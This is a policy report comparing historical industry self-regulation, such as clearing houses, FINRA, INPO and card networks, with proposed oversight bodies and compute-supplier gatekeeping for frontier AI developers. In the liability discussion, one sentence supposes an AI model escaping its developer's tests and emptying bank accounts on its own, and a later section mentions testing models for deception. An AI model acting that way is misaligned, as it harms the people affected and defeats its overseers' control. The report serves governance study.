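On a Saturday afternoon, officials told the clearing house that the three banks would not open on Monday unless someone guaranteed their deposits. Some bankers wanted to let the banks fail as a lesson to others (Tallman and Moen, 1995, *Private Sector Responses to the Panic of 1907*). Forgan persuaded the bankers to take over the deposits, and the clearing house's members paid every depositor in full, at a heavy loss.

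#### The Chicago examiner

The members then hired their own examiner. Tallman and Moen date the examiner's office to 1905, but Forgan says examinations began in 1906, and other records from the period give a start date of 1 June 1906. The earlier date is probably that of the failure that prompted the decision.

The examiner and his assistants inspected each bank at least once a year, including banks that cleared through a member. They checked its assets, looked for loans to its own officers and judged which debts it was unlikely to recover. The examiner sent the full report to the bank's president, notified every director that the report existed and asked them to confirm that they had received the notice.

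The committee of rival bankers saw much less. If the examiner was satisfied, he told the committee only that. If he wasn't, he reported the bad loans or irregularities he had found. The committee could demand the full report only if the bank was in serious danger. Forgan said this kept committee members from using the reports to compete for good customers, and he saw little risk that they would compete for bad ones. A cloud supplier that received only a pass or fail for a developer would be in a similar position.

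Some cities also worried that a bank might hire the examiner to learn its competitors' secrets. St. Louis barred its examiner from working for a financial institution within 300 miles for three years after he left, unless the committee agreed. Philadelphia set the limit at 250 miles and five years, which ruled out jobs in New York.

A bank whose statements did not satisfy the committee could lose its clearing privileges. The committee didn't have to wait for a legal default, and Forgan thought its members could recognise a bad debt even if they would struggle to define one. Members could therefore act sooner than the Comptroller, but they also had a great deal of discretion over a competitor.

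By December 1912, 17 other cities had followed Chicago. Forgan reported that banks had accepted almost every suggestion, but he had helped create the system and said he could not discuss individual cases. He also admitted that any supervisor would hesitate to take a step that might close a bank, because shareholders and depositors would blame the supervisor.

#### Lending to each other in a panic

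Banks lend out most of the money customers deposit. If too many customers want cash at once, even a sound bank can run out.

Clearing houses responded by issuing loan certificates to members. A bank with $1 million of good bonds might pledge them to the clearing house and receive $750,000 of certificates. It could use these to pay other members, who had to accept them, and keep its cash for depositors. If the bank failed and its bonds sold for too little to cover its certificates, the other members would share the loss. *The Panic of 1907* (Tallman, 2012) describes the certificates as effectively guaranteed by the entire membership and gives their interest rate in New York as 6%.

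A member could therefore count on help that an outsider could not. But members had reason to help only banks whose condition they knew, since they might have to cover the debt.

#### New York's reserve rule

Trust companies began by managing private estates, but by 1907 they held nearly a third of New York's deposits. Unlike national banks, they could invest in property and shares, and they usually kept only about 5% of deposits in cash. National banks in New York had to keep 25% in reserve and complained of unfair competition.

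In 1903 the New York clearing house told trust companies that used its services to hold more cash. The requirement started at 5% of deposits in June 1903, rose to 7.5% in February 1904 and was to reach between 10% and 15% in June 1904. For a trust with $50 million of deposits, going from 5% to 10% meant holding another $2.5 million in cash. If it could have lent that money at 4%, the increase would have cost it $100,000 a year in interest.

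Many trusts gave up access instead. Tallman and Moen say these trusts had been full members, but Tallman later wrote that they declined an offer of membership in 1903. The rule covered nonmembers that cleared through a member, so most of the trusts had probably been using the clearing house indirectly.

The rule was meant to make the trusts safer, and the 10% reserve it required was less than half of what national banks had to hold. But clearing was worth less to trusts than to banks, because trust customers wrote fewer checks, and some trusts left. Those trusts kept money at the national banks and lent to the same stock market, so their problems could still spread to members.

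#### The fall of Knickerbocker Trust

On 16 October 1907 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from banks linked to the two men. The clearing house examined those that were its members, declared them solvent, lent them money and forced out their managers, which calmed depositors.

The Knickerbocker Trust Company fared worse. According to Moen and Tallman's essay *The Panic of 1907*, news broke on 18 October that Knickerbocker's president, Charles Barney, was an associate of Morse. Depositors started withdrawing their money, and the National Bank of Commerce, which cleared Knickerbocker's checks, lent it money to pay them.

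On Monday 21 October the National Bank of Commerce asked the clearing house for a loan on Knickerbocker's behalf. The clearing house refused because it kept its resources for members. The bank then announced that it would stop clearing for Knickerbocker. Tallman suggests it did so because, if Knickerbocker failed, it would have had to wait for repayment like an ordinary depositor.

The financier J. P. Morgan had Benjamin Strong, a vice president at another trust company, inspect Knickerbocker's books, but Strong could not tell in time whether Knickerbocker was solvent. Morgan declined to help. On 22 October depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Knickerbocker closed at noon. Accounts of how much they withdrew range from just over $6 million to nearly $8 million.

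Knickerbocker's status is disputed. *A Vote of No Confidence*, a chapter from a book on the panic, calls it one of three trust-company members and says it had followed the reserve and reporting rules. But Knickerbocker needed another bank to clear its checks, which a full member would not have, and the clearing house treated it as an outsider. If it did follow the rules, it had accepted the obligations of access without getting a right to emergency loans.

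Nobody has shown that Knickerbocker was insolvent. It reopened in March 1908 with $2.4 million of new capital. By then the panic had spread to other trusts, and New York's trusts as a group had lost more than 36% of their deposits between August and December. The clearing house did not approve loan certificates until 26 October, and only members could receive them.

#### Would membership have helped?

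In Chicago, the larger trusts belonged to the clearing house, and the examiner's inspections covered them. Chicago had considered a reserve rule like New York's but never adopted it. During the panic, demand deposits in Chicago fell 6% at trusts and 7% at national banks, according to Tallman and Moen, and no trust or national bank there failed. In *Clearinghouse Membership and Deposit Contraction during the Panic of 1907* (2000), Moen and Tallman compare balance sheets in New York and Chicago and find that members lost a smaller share of their demand deposits than non-members.

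That doesn't prove membership made the difference. New York's banks and trusts were more exposed to the stock market, and the panic began there. *A Failure of Regulation* (2014) argues that depositors abandoned particular trusts because of false rumours, not poor regulation. Frydman and Hilt's *The Panic of 1907* also finds that some depositors wrongly thought their trusts were involved in a scandal.

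These explanations are compatible. A false rumour does less damage if someone trusted already knows the company's condition. The New York clearing house could vouch for Heinze's member banks within days, whereas Strong had to begin examining Knickerbocker's books during a run.

### Stock exchanges and FINRA

#### Listing on an exchange

A company that lists its shares on a stock exchange can reach many more investors. In return, it has to publish audited accounts, keep an audit committee of independent directors and meet minimum standards such as a share price of at least $1. A company that falls short usually gets time to comply before the exchange removes it. After that, its shares can still trade elsewhere, but with fewer buyers and often at a lower price.

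The New York Stock Exchange relies heavily on auditors paid by the companies it lists. Enron, an energy company, had audited accounts and a listing on the exchange while it hid large debts. The exchange delisted Enron in January 2002, more than a month after the company went bankrupt. Congress responded by creating a board, under the SEC, to inspect auditors.

#### Compulsory membership in FINRA

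Stockbroking firms that deal with the public in the United States generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the SEC supervises, whereas companies can choose between exchanges. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of about $1.3 billion, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Some proposals for AI copy this model.

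FINRA members file financial reports and give FINRA's examiners access to their records. Examiners might check whether a firm has enough capital, whether it keeps customers' money separate from its own and whether its managers supervise its brokers. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it.

Most directors on FINRA's board must come from outside the industry, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules. Thomas says minor rule changes take effect at once, although the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes require public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

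A firm can appeal a FINRA penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A firm that can't trade during its appeal may go out of business before it wins. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) points out that for most brokers, expulsion can mean leaving the industry.

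#### The odd-eighths scandal

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 researchers found that for many large stocks the dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it might have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would have lost $250 instead of $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its dealers, who had great influence over it. Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to require broader boards, with seats reserved for the public.

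FINRA and its predecessor had examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm many times, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority over. Thomas notes that FINRA later created a whistleblower office.

The SEC's role has grown since the 1930s, when its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Frazier recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short. Each new check on a private body makes it harder for that body to protect its members unfairly, but also makes it slower and more like a government agency.

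### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran other reactors feared that a second accident anywhere could shut down all their plants, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Thomas describes it as an unsupervised self-regulatory organisation because no government agency approves its rules.

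Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other power companies visits each plant. They watch operators at work, read maintenance records and question managers, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A team might check whether workers report small mistakes as well as whether the equipment meets the rules.

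INPO doesn't publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to be frank with the examiners. But chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting, where those with poor grades have to face the heads of companies that would suffer if theirs had an accident.

#### The link to insurance

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies jointly own, insures their plants against damage. It requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Losing INPO membership would therefore put a plant's insurance at risk, but it would not cancel its operating licence.

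Nuclear plant operators also share the cost of harm to the public. Thomas puts the first layer of private insurance at $500 million. If an accident costs more, federal law makes all operators contribute, including those whose plants are well run, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, that adds over $14 billion.

#### Peach Bottom

INPO had repeatedly criticised how Philadelphia Electric managed Peach Bottom, its plant in Pennsylvania, but the company did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

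Philadelphia Electric then had to convince the NRC that it was safe to restart its reactors. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote to the company that its recovery plan did not deal with the failures of its senior management, and the NRC learned of his criticism. The company's chairman and president left soon afterwards. The NRC did not let the first of the two reactors restart until April 1989.

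The NRC had the legal power to keep the plant closed, which INPO lacked. INPO contributed a blunt judgment of the company's leadership from people who knew how to run a reactor. Its earlier warnings had changed little while the plant could keep operating, but the same kind of warning had much more influence once the plant needed the NRC's approval to restart.

Unplanned shutdowns at US reactors became much rarer in the decades after INPO was created. But the NRC also tightened its oversight over the same period, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

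### Card networks' rules for merchants

In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on a common security standard for businesses that handle card details. A council the networks founded has maintained it since 2006. Merchants must protect stored card numbers, control who can access them and test their systems, among other things.

Larger merchants face more examination. One with more than six million transactions a year on a network generally needs a yearly assessment, often by an outside firm that the council has approved but the merchant pays. A small shop usually fills in a questionnaire about itself, and its disclosures mostly go unchecked.

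The networks enforce the standard through the banks that process merchants' payments. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can charge the shop's bank, which can recover the money from the shop under their contract. The bank can also stop serving the shop and put it on a list for five years, where other banks will see it when they check. Being unable to take cards could ruin an online shop. Nvidia's conditions reach developers in a similar way, through the cloud companies that buy its chips.

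Target, a large American retailer, passed its security assessment in September 2013. Within about three months, criminals had used a contractor's login to get into its systems and steal some 40 million card numbers. The assessment described Target's security at one point in time and did not ensure that the company would stay secure over the following year.

Target kept its right to take cards, but in 2015 it agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that had issued the affected Visa cards. A financial penalty was much easier to impose than a ban, which would have hurt millions of shoppers and cost the networks their fees.

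### Shared losses and state power

| System | What access was worth | What members disclosed | Who examined | What expulsion did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing houses | Cheap settlement and, for full members, loans in a panic | Regular balance-sheet figures | From 1906 in Chicago, a jointly hired examiner | Cut off direct clearing and emergency loans | New York's trusts stayed outside |
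| Exchange listing | More investors | Audited accounts | Auditors whom the company paid | Moved shares to a smaller market | Enron hid its debts |
| FINRA | The right to deal with the public | Financial reports and internal records | FINRA staff | Usually ended the business | Dealers kept prices wide |
| INPO | Insurance and standing in the industry | Full access to the plant | INPO staff and other companies' experts | Put insurance at risk | Peach Bottom ignored warnings |
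| Card networks | Card payments | Security assessments or questionnaires | Approved firms, or the merchant itself | Stopped card payments | Target passed, then lost card data |

Clearing houses and INPO are the clearest examples of shared losses giving members a reason to examine their competitors closely, even though no law required it. Chicago's banks hired an examiner only after they had paid for Walsh's failure, and nuclear companies know they may have to pay for one another's accidents.

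An admission system can work without much sharing of losses. Brokers pay into a fund that covers customers of failed firms, up to $500,000 each, but FINRA's authority comes from the law that requires brokers to join it. The card networks use contracts to put much of the cost of a breach on the merchant that let it happen.

Compute suppliers would lose rent if a developer went bankrupt, and some would also lose their investment in it. They would bear much less of the harm if its AI helped criminals attack a hospital. Self-interest would therefore give them more reason to check a developer's finances than its safety tests. That could change if they expected one developer's accident to bring restrictions on the whole industry, as nuclear companies did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, or if a law or contract made them pay for part of the damage.

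A private body can sometimes do more than a regulator. Chicago's clearing house, through its examiner, could act on a bad loan while the Comptroller was still waiting for the loan to meet a legal definition. Even so, the banks dealt with Walsh only after public officials gave them an ultimatum, and the NRC had to close Peach Bottom. The card networks need less help from the state, partly because merchants have few other ways to take cards and partly because money can repair most of the harm from a stolen card number. Money could not repair most of the harm from a pandemic that started with an AI model's advice.

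A government can also regulate companies that would rather stay out of an admission system. According to Frydman and Hilt, New York State raised the trusts' reserve requirements after the panic, so a trust saved less by avoiding the clearing house. The clearing house readmitted trusts in May 1911. Moen and Tallman (1999) argue that the trusts' position outside the clearing house's control also helps explain why the movement for a central bank succeeded after this panic and not after an earlier one.

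## Which industry-run systems have been proposed for frontier AI?

Since 2025, several people and companies have proposed private bodies to set and enforce rules for frontier developers. These bodies would mostly decide whether a model is fit to release, and none would control whether a developer gets the chips to train it. One would, however, collect a levy from compute suppliers and stop cloud companies from offering certain foreign models.

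The debate sped up in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies called the government's moves excessive and that technology executives complained about its case-by-case approach.

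### Dean Ball's private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several competing private bodies, each licensed by the government. Developers could choose whether to join one. Those that did would follow its technical standards and undergo its annual audits. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a participating developer's model could not sue the developer under tort law, which covers injury and property damage.

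If a criminal used a certified model to empty bank accounts, the victims couldn't sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could still sue if the model had instead escaped from the developer's own tests and emptied the accounts itself.

A body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards. A government commission could also revoke a body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection. Ball hopes this would keep developers away from the most lenient body, because they could lose their own protection after another member's accident. Thomas doubts this would work for the small specialist bodies Ball also wants, since a body with few members creates little peer pressure. Ball expects the bodies to compete partly on cost, which suggests that developers would pay them.

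The bargain depends on lawmakers being willing to limit developers' liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to limit it, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said holding developers responsible for what they build was the best safeguard.

Ball rejects using compute to govern domestic developers. Export controls deny chips to foreign rivals, and he thinks it would be senseless to deny them to the US economy. He also warns that monitoring built into chips would create a security weakness in all of them. These arguments are weaker against a condition that applies only to a few very large customers, because it wouldn't affect most of the economy or require special chips. Ball accepts a similar bargain for data centres, which could get federal permits more easily if they met strict cybersecurity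 requirements.

### Mark Thomas's supervised SRO

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed that Congress create an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. Every large developer would have to join.

Thomas suggested starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management among developers. He wrote that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. Google and Microsoft helped found the Forum in 2023 and Amazon joined in 2024, so its members include the three largest cloud suppliers. But membership is voluntary, so a developer that disliked one of the Forum's rules could leave, and the Forum has neither legal authority nor a government supervisor.

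In July, Thomas (2026) published a much more detailed version, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, which no longer names the Forum. Membership would cover any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP. The supervising agency could change this threshold and would eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them.

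#### The board and the rules

In the April version, each developer had its own seat on the board. In July, Thomas proposed that developers elect a smaller number of representatives and that independent members outnumber them by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. On a board with seven independent and five industry members, three industry members could block a candidate whom all seven independents supported. The rule should keep out people the industry can't work with, but it also lets developers block a critic.

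The body's technical staff would draft rules with help from experts on loan from developers, and the agency would have to approve the rules. Thomas worries that the body would write only the minimum the law required. The agency could therefore ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate.

Thomas would build the agency from parts of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Until Congress acted, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and the government could buy AI only from those that followed its standards.

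#### Examination and penalties

Examiners would audit how a developer selects data, trains models and monitors them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. Developers would also appoint safety officers to sign off on the tests. The officers might need a licence from the body, which would give them a personal reason to refuse to approve bad work.

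The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring. The agency would handle serious violations, for which it could suspend a model or impose a large fine. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

### Google's version

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The FARO would also start with the 10^26 FLOP threshold, then switch to a test of whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Industry would fund it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department supervise it. The FARO could base some of its rules on the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines.

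Until the FARO had set its own standards, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its published safety framework. Before releasing a major new model, a developer would also have to attest that it had followed the framework. Later, auditors could check models against the FARO's standards.

The auditors would work from a standard set of documents, such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and limits. Developers could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report. The auditors would then send it to the FARO confidentially. This process would protect trade secrets, but the examination may be shallow. METR relied on staff interviews and internal data when it studied Anthropic, and an auditor with only the standard documents might never see such evidence.

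Google says the FARO would enforce its standards but doesn't set out penalties. Google is one of the largest compute suppliers, but its plan gives them no role in frontier oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules.

### Demis Hassabis's standards body

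Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would use a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

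The tests would check for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Most board members would be independent, and Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Developers would fund it. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

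Thirty days is short for a thorough examination. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic mainly studying one subject. A check just before release would also miss any earlier internal use.

The benchmark threshold would be hard to use for training compute, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A cloud company deciding whether to rent out 100,000 chips would need to know how much compute the developer planned to use and how it had treated its earlier models.

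Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan, but the heads of the other leading developers also have their own ideas. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model from the first day. Altman favours an international forum that would certify countries and companies. This would also be an admission system, but the reward would be access to frontier models and markets rather than to chips.

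### The plan from the Treasury

On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA. The regulator would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not establish how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would run.

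Thomas sees the SEC as an awkward choice. It has more experience than any other agency in supervising self-regulatory bodies, but it lacks the technical experts and security clearances needed to test models for cyber and biological threats.

In September Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on an AI framework, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also warned against letting large developers capture their regulator. Later that month Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with Nvidia and five AI companies.

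Administration officials met the six companies again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire external auditors by the end of December. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, adds that an independent committee should meet by the January deadline to assess whether the companies are complying with the accord.

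Neither account of the meeting mentions a regulator under the SEC. It is unclear whether the administration is still considering Bessent's plan. For now, the companies are hiring their own auditors.

### Where compute enters these plans

Apart from the Treasury plan, whose details are not public, the proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who would belong | Examination | Main penalty | Who would pay | Role of compute suppliers |
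|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private certification | Developers that choose to | Yearly audit by a licensed private body | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Probably developers | None |
| Thomas's SRO, July version | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Staff of the SRO, before and after release | Suspension of a model, or a fine | Compute suppliers, through a levy | Pay the levy and refuse to host certain foreign models |
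| Google's FARO | Developers of frontier models | Yearly audit by an outside firm | Not specified | Industry | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks | Tests up to 30 days before release | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are mandatory | Developers | None |

Suppliers would pay Thomas's levy, a percentage of spending on compute, and pass the cost on to their customers. In April he had wanted developers to pay fees directly, but a levy would spread the cost more widely and make the body less dependent on any one developer.

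A very small levy could raise enough. The world spends roughly $224 billion a year on cloud infrastructure for AI, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If all of that spending fell under the levy, a rate of 0.1% would raise $224 million. Thomas thinks good engineers cost $1 million a year each, so that would pay for more than 200 of them. But if the levy applied only to sales, Google would pay nothing on the chips it uses itself, while Anthropic would pay on those it rents.

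Thomas would also prohibit cloud hosts from offering a foreign developer's closed model unless the SRO had certified the US version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have to be on a register of models that had passed the supervising agency's tests. Companies that deployed one would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards.

A cloud company would therefore have to check a list and refuse to run some finished models for customers. The rule wouldn't restrict training, so a Chinese developer that couldn't offer its model through Amazon's cloud could still rent Amazon's chips to train its next one.

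### Suppliers as gatekeepers

None of these proposals is a full scheme in which suppliers jointly decide which developers to admit. Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 suggestion to reserve top chips for buyers who accept minimum standards comes closer, but it dealt with sales and included no examiner and no way to appeal.

In *Cloud Infrastructure as a Regulatory Layer for AI?*, a slide deck for the AI Disclosures Project, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) suggest that cloud companies could enforce agreed standards for AI, much as Visa and Mastercard already set rules for online businesses. Cloud companies might check who their customers are, require basic safeguards on the models they host and automatically score new customers' code. The scoring would be hard to reconcile with cloud companies' usual promise not to read customers' code.

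Strauss and O'Reilly call this a hypothesis to debate and, if necessary, reject. They ask whose standards the cloud companies would enforce, and warn that using infrastructure as a weapon pushes people towards alternatives. Their example is the card networks' part in sanctions against Russia. The deck doesn't specify who would examine developers or how a developer could appeal.

The US government's AI "clearinghouse" differs from the bank clearing houses because it has no members to examine or expel. Trump ordered the Treasury to set it up in June 2026 to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

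### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, not a published proposal. A private body, supervised by a government agency and funded by a levy on compute, examines developers. By agreement or by law, the main compute suppliers serve large developers only if those developers hold the body's certificate.

#### From application to certificate

A developer needs a certificate to use more than about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is enough to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer in the opening case wants 100,000 chips, so it applies, naming its parent company, subsidiaries and all its suppliers. Suppliers also report every order above 5,000 chips to the body, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its order.

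The developer then submits its file on finances and safety. Examiners check it against bank statements and suppliers' bills, interview staff and repeat a sample of the safety tests. At the pace of METR's study, covering all six safety items would take about 160 person-weeks, or eight weeks for a team of 20, so the developer has to apply well before it needs the chips.

If the developer passes, it gets a certificate valid for six months. For a minor failing, such as a late incident report, the body issues a provisional certificate with a deadline for fixing the problem, as Frazier recommends.

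#### The supplier's check

The body publishes a register that lists each developer's legal name, whether its certificate is valid, and when the certificate expires. The cloud company checks the register before it signs a contract and again before it delivers more chips, but it never sees the file. Internal use is not exempt, so Google has to check the register before giving more chips to Google DeepMind.

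The developer applies for renewal two months before its certificate expires, and the examiners concentrate on what has changed. If they haven't decided by the expiry date, the old certificate stays valid until they do, so a shortage of examiners can't cut off a developer that has done nothing wrong.

#### Notice and appeal

Suppose the second examination finds that the developer used a new model internally for six weeks before finishing its safety tests. The body gives the developer written notice and 30 days to correct the problem or dispute the finding. It doesn't tell suppliers yet.

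If the developer disputes the finding, a panel with no members from suppliers or rival developers hears its appeal within another 30 days. The developer can then go to the government agency and to a court. During the appeal it keeps its existing chips but can't add any, so it loses time against its rivals but will still be in business if it wins.

#### Staged withdrawal

If the developer loses its appeal and still won't fix the problem, suppliers withdraw its chips in stages. For example, the developer might use 60,000 chips for training and research and 40,000 to serve customers.

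| Days after the final decision | Chips for training and research | Chips for serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 240 | 0 | 0 |

A hospital that relies on the developer's model would have eight months to find another one. The developer can stop the withdrawal at any stage by passing a new examination. If there is immediate danger, the agency can order suppliers to halt a training run at once, subject to quick court review.

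The suppliers would have to stop the developer from moving its training to the 40,000 chips that serve customers. Slower connections between those chips would make such a move harder but might not prevent it. The design also gives the examining body enormous power, because a single wrong finding could cut a developer off from all its suppliers.

### Objections and replies

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a private body with so much power would gradually become a government agency in all but name. The body could exercise public power without answering to the public if the government supervised it loosely, while tight supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

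He would divide the work among several private bodies, which would develop tests and carry out audits. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI set minimum standards for all of them. A federal agency would either decide whether to suspend or exclude a developer, or promptly review such a decision before it took effect. Applied to the illustrative design, this would let examiners recommend withdrawing a certificate but leave the decision to the agency.

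Thomas published his July design two weeks before Frazier's essay. They disagree more about the number of bodies than about penalties, since Thomas also leaves the heaviest penalties mainly to the government. Specialist bodies would probably know their subjects better. But a frontier model can have both cyber and biological abilities, so its developer might have to give several examiners the same records. Frazier also acknowledges that developers might try to choose the most lenient body.

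#### Control by the industry

Other critics expect a private regulator to go easy on the companies that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy cited by Kahn thought at least 13 deserved it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but says it can't replace public oversight.

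Thomas replies that industry can capture any regulator, and that developers already influence policy through private lobbying. He says independent board members would help, as would an agency that could enforce the rules itself. He also expects developers to want their rivals examined, because most rules cost some companies more than others.

That last argument works when a rule affects developers unequally. If a weaker safety test would save every developer money, none has a commercial reason to complain. The Nasdaq dealers in the odd-eighths scandal were competitors too, but they all gained from wide price gaps. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, which he thinks would make them easier to watch but give each one more power.

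#### Small developers

Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, so the cost of following the rules would hardly matter. This argument is more convincing for a company that trains its own frontier model than for a small company that wants to adapt an open-weight model. Thomas would have the government pay for some of the tests on open-weight models, which would reduce the burden.

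#### Voluntary rules

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in Kahn's Fortune article that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, as Hassabis proposes. But he wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Hassabis says mandatory tests could follow quickly once the voluntary ones work, but he gives no date.

BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation programmes, points out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that a developer can share a model for the government's voluntary review without having to meet any standard. The non-profit still supports self-regulation if the body that checks companies is independent.

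#### A government regulator instead

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages as his proposed SRO, including industry funding and high salaries. He doubts it would, because Congress doesn't write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year. He also points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board might be better protected from political pressure.

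Neither kind of regulator could easily control a foreign government that builds a dangerous model for its own military. Kahn points out that such a government wouldn't care about access to the US market. A condition on training compute could affect it earlier, but only if it needed chips from suppliers that enforced the condition.

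## Would the law let suppliers refuse a developer?

In the United States, a supplier acting alone can usually refuse to supply a developer that won't accept an examination. If several suppliers agree to refuse, they risk breaking antitrust (competition) law, and a court may not accept safety as a defence. Congress could remove most of that risk by requiring the refusal, but the Constitution would still limit how much power Congress could give a private body. European law is stricter than US law with a supplier that dominates its market.

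### When one supplier refuses

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company that acts entirely alone can't break it. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or trying to, which a company can do by itself.

Colgate, the soap maker, refused to sell to shops that charged less than the prices it set. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company that isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly can choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. The cloud company in the opening case does much the same when it tells developers it rents chips only to those that accept examiners.

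A supplier has less freedom to refuse customers when it enlists other companies to help. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled against the drug maker Parke, Davis & Co., which had used its wholesalers to cut off shops that sold below its prices. A chip supplier that made neoclouds turn away unexamined developers would also be relying on agreements with other companies. The condition could still be lawful, because courts now weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between a supplier and its distributors.

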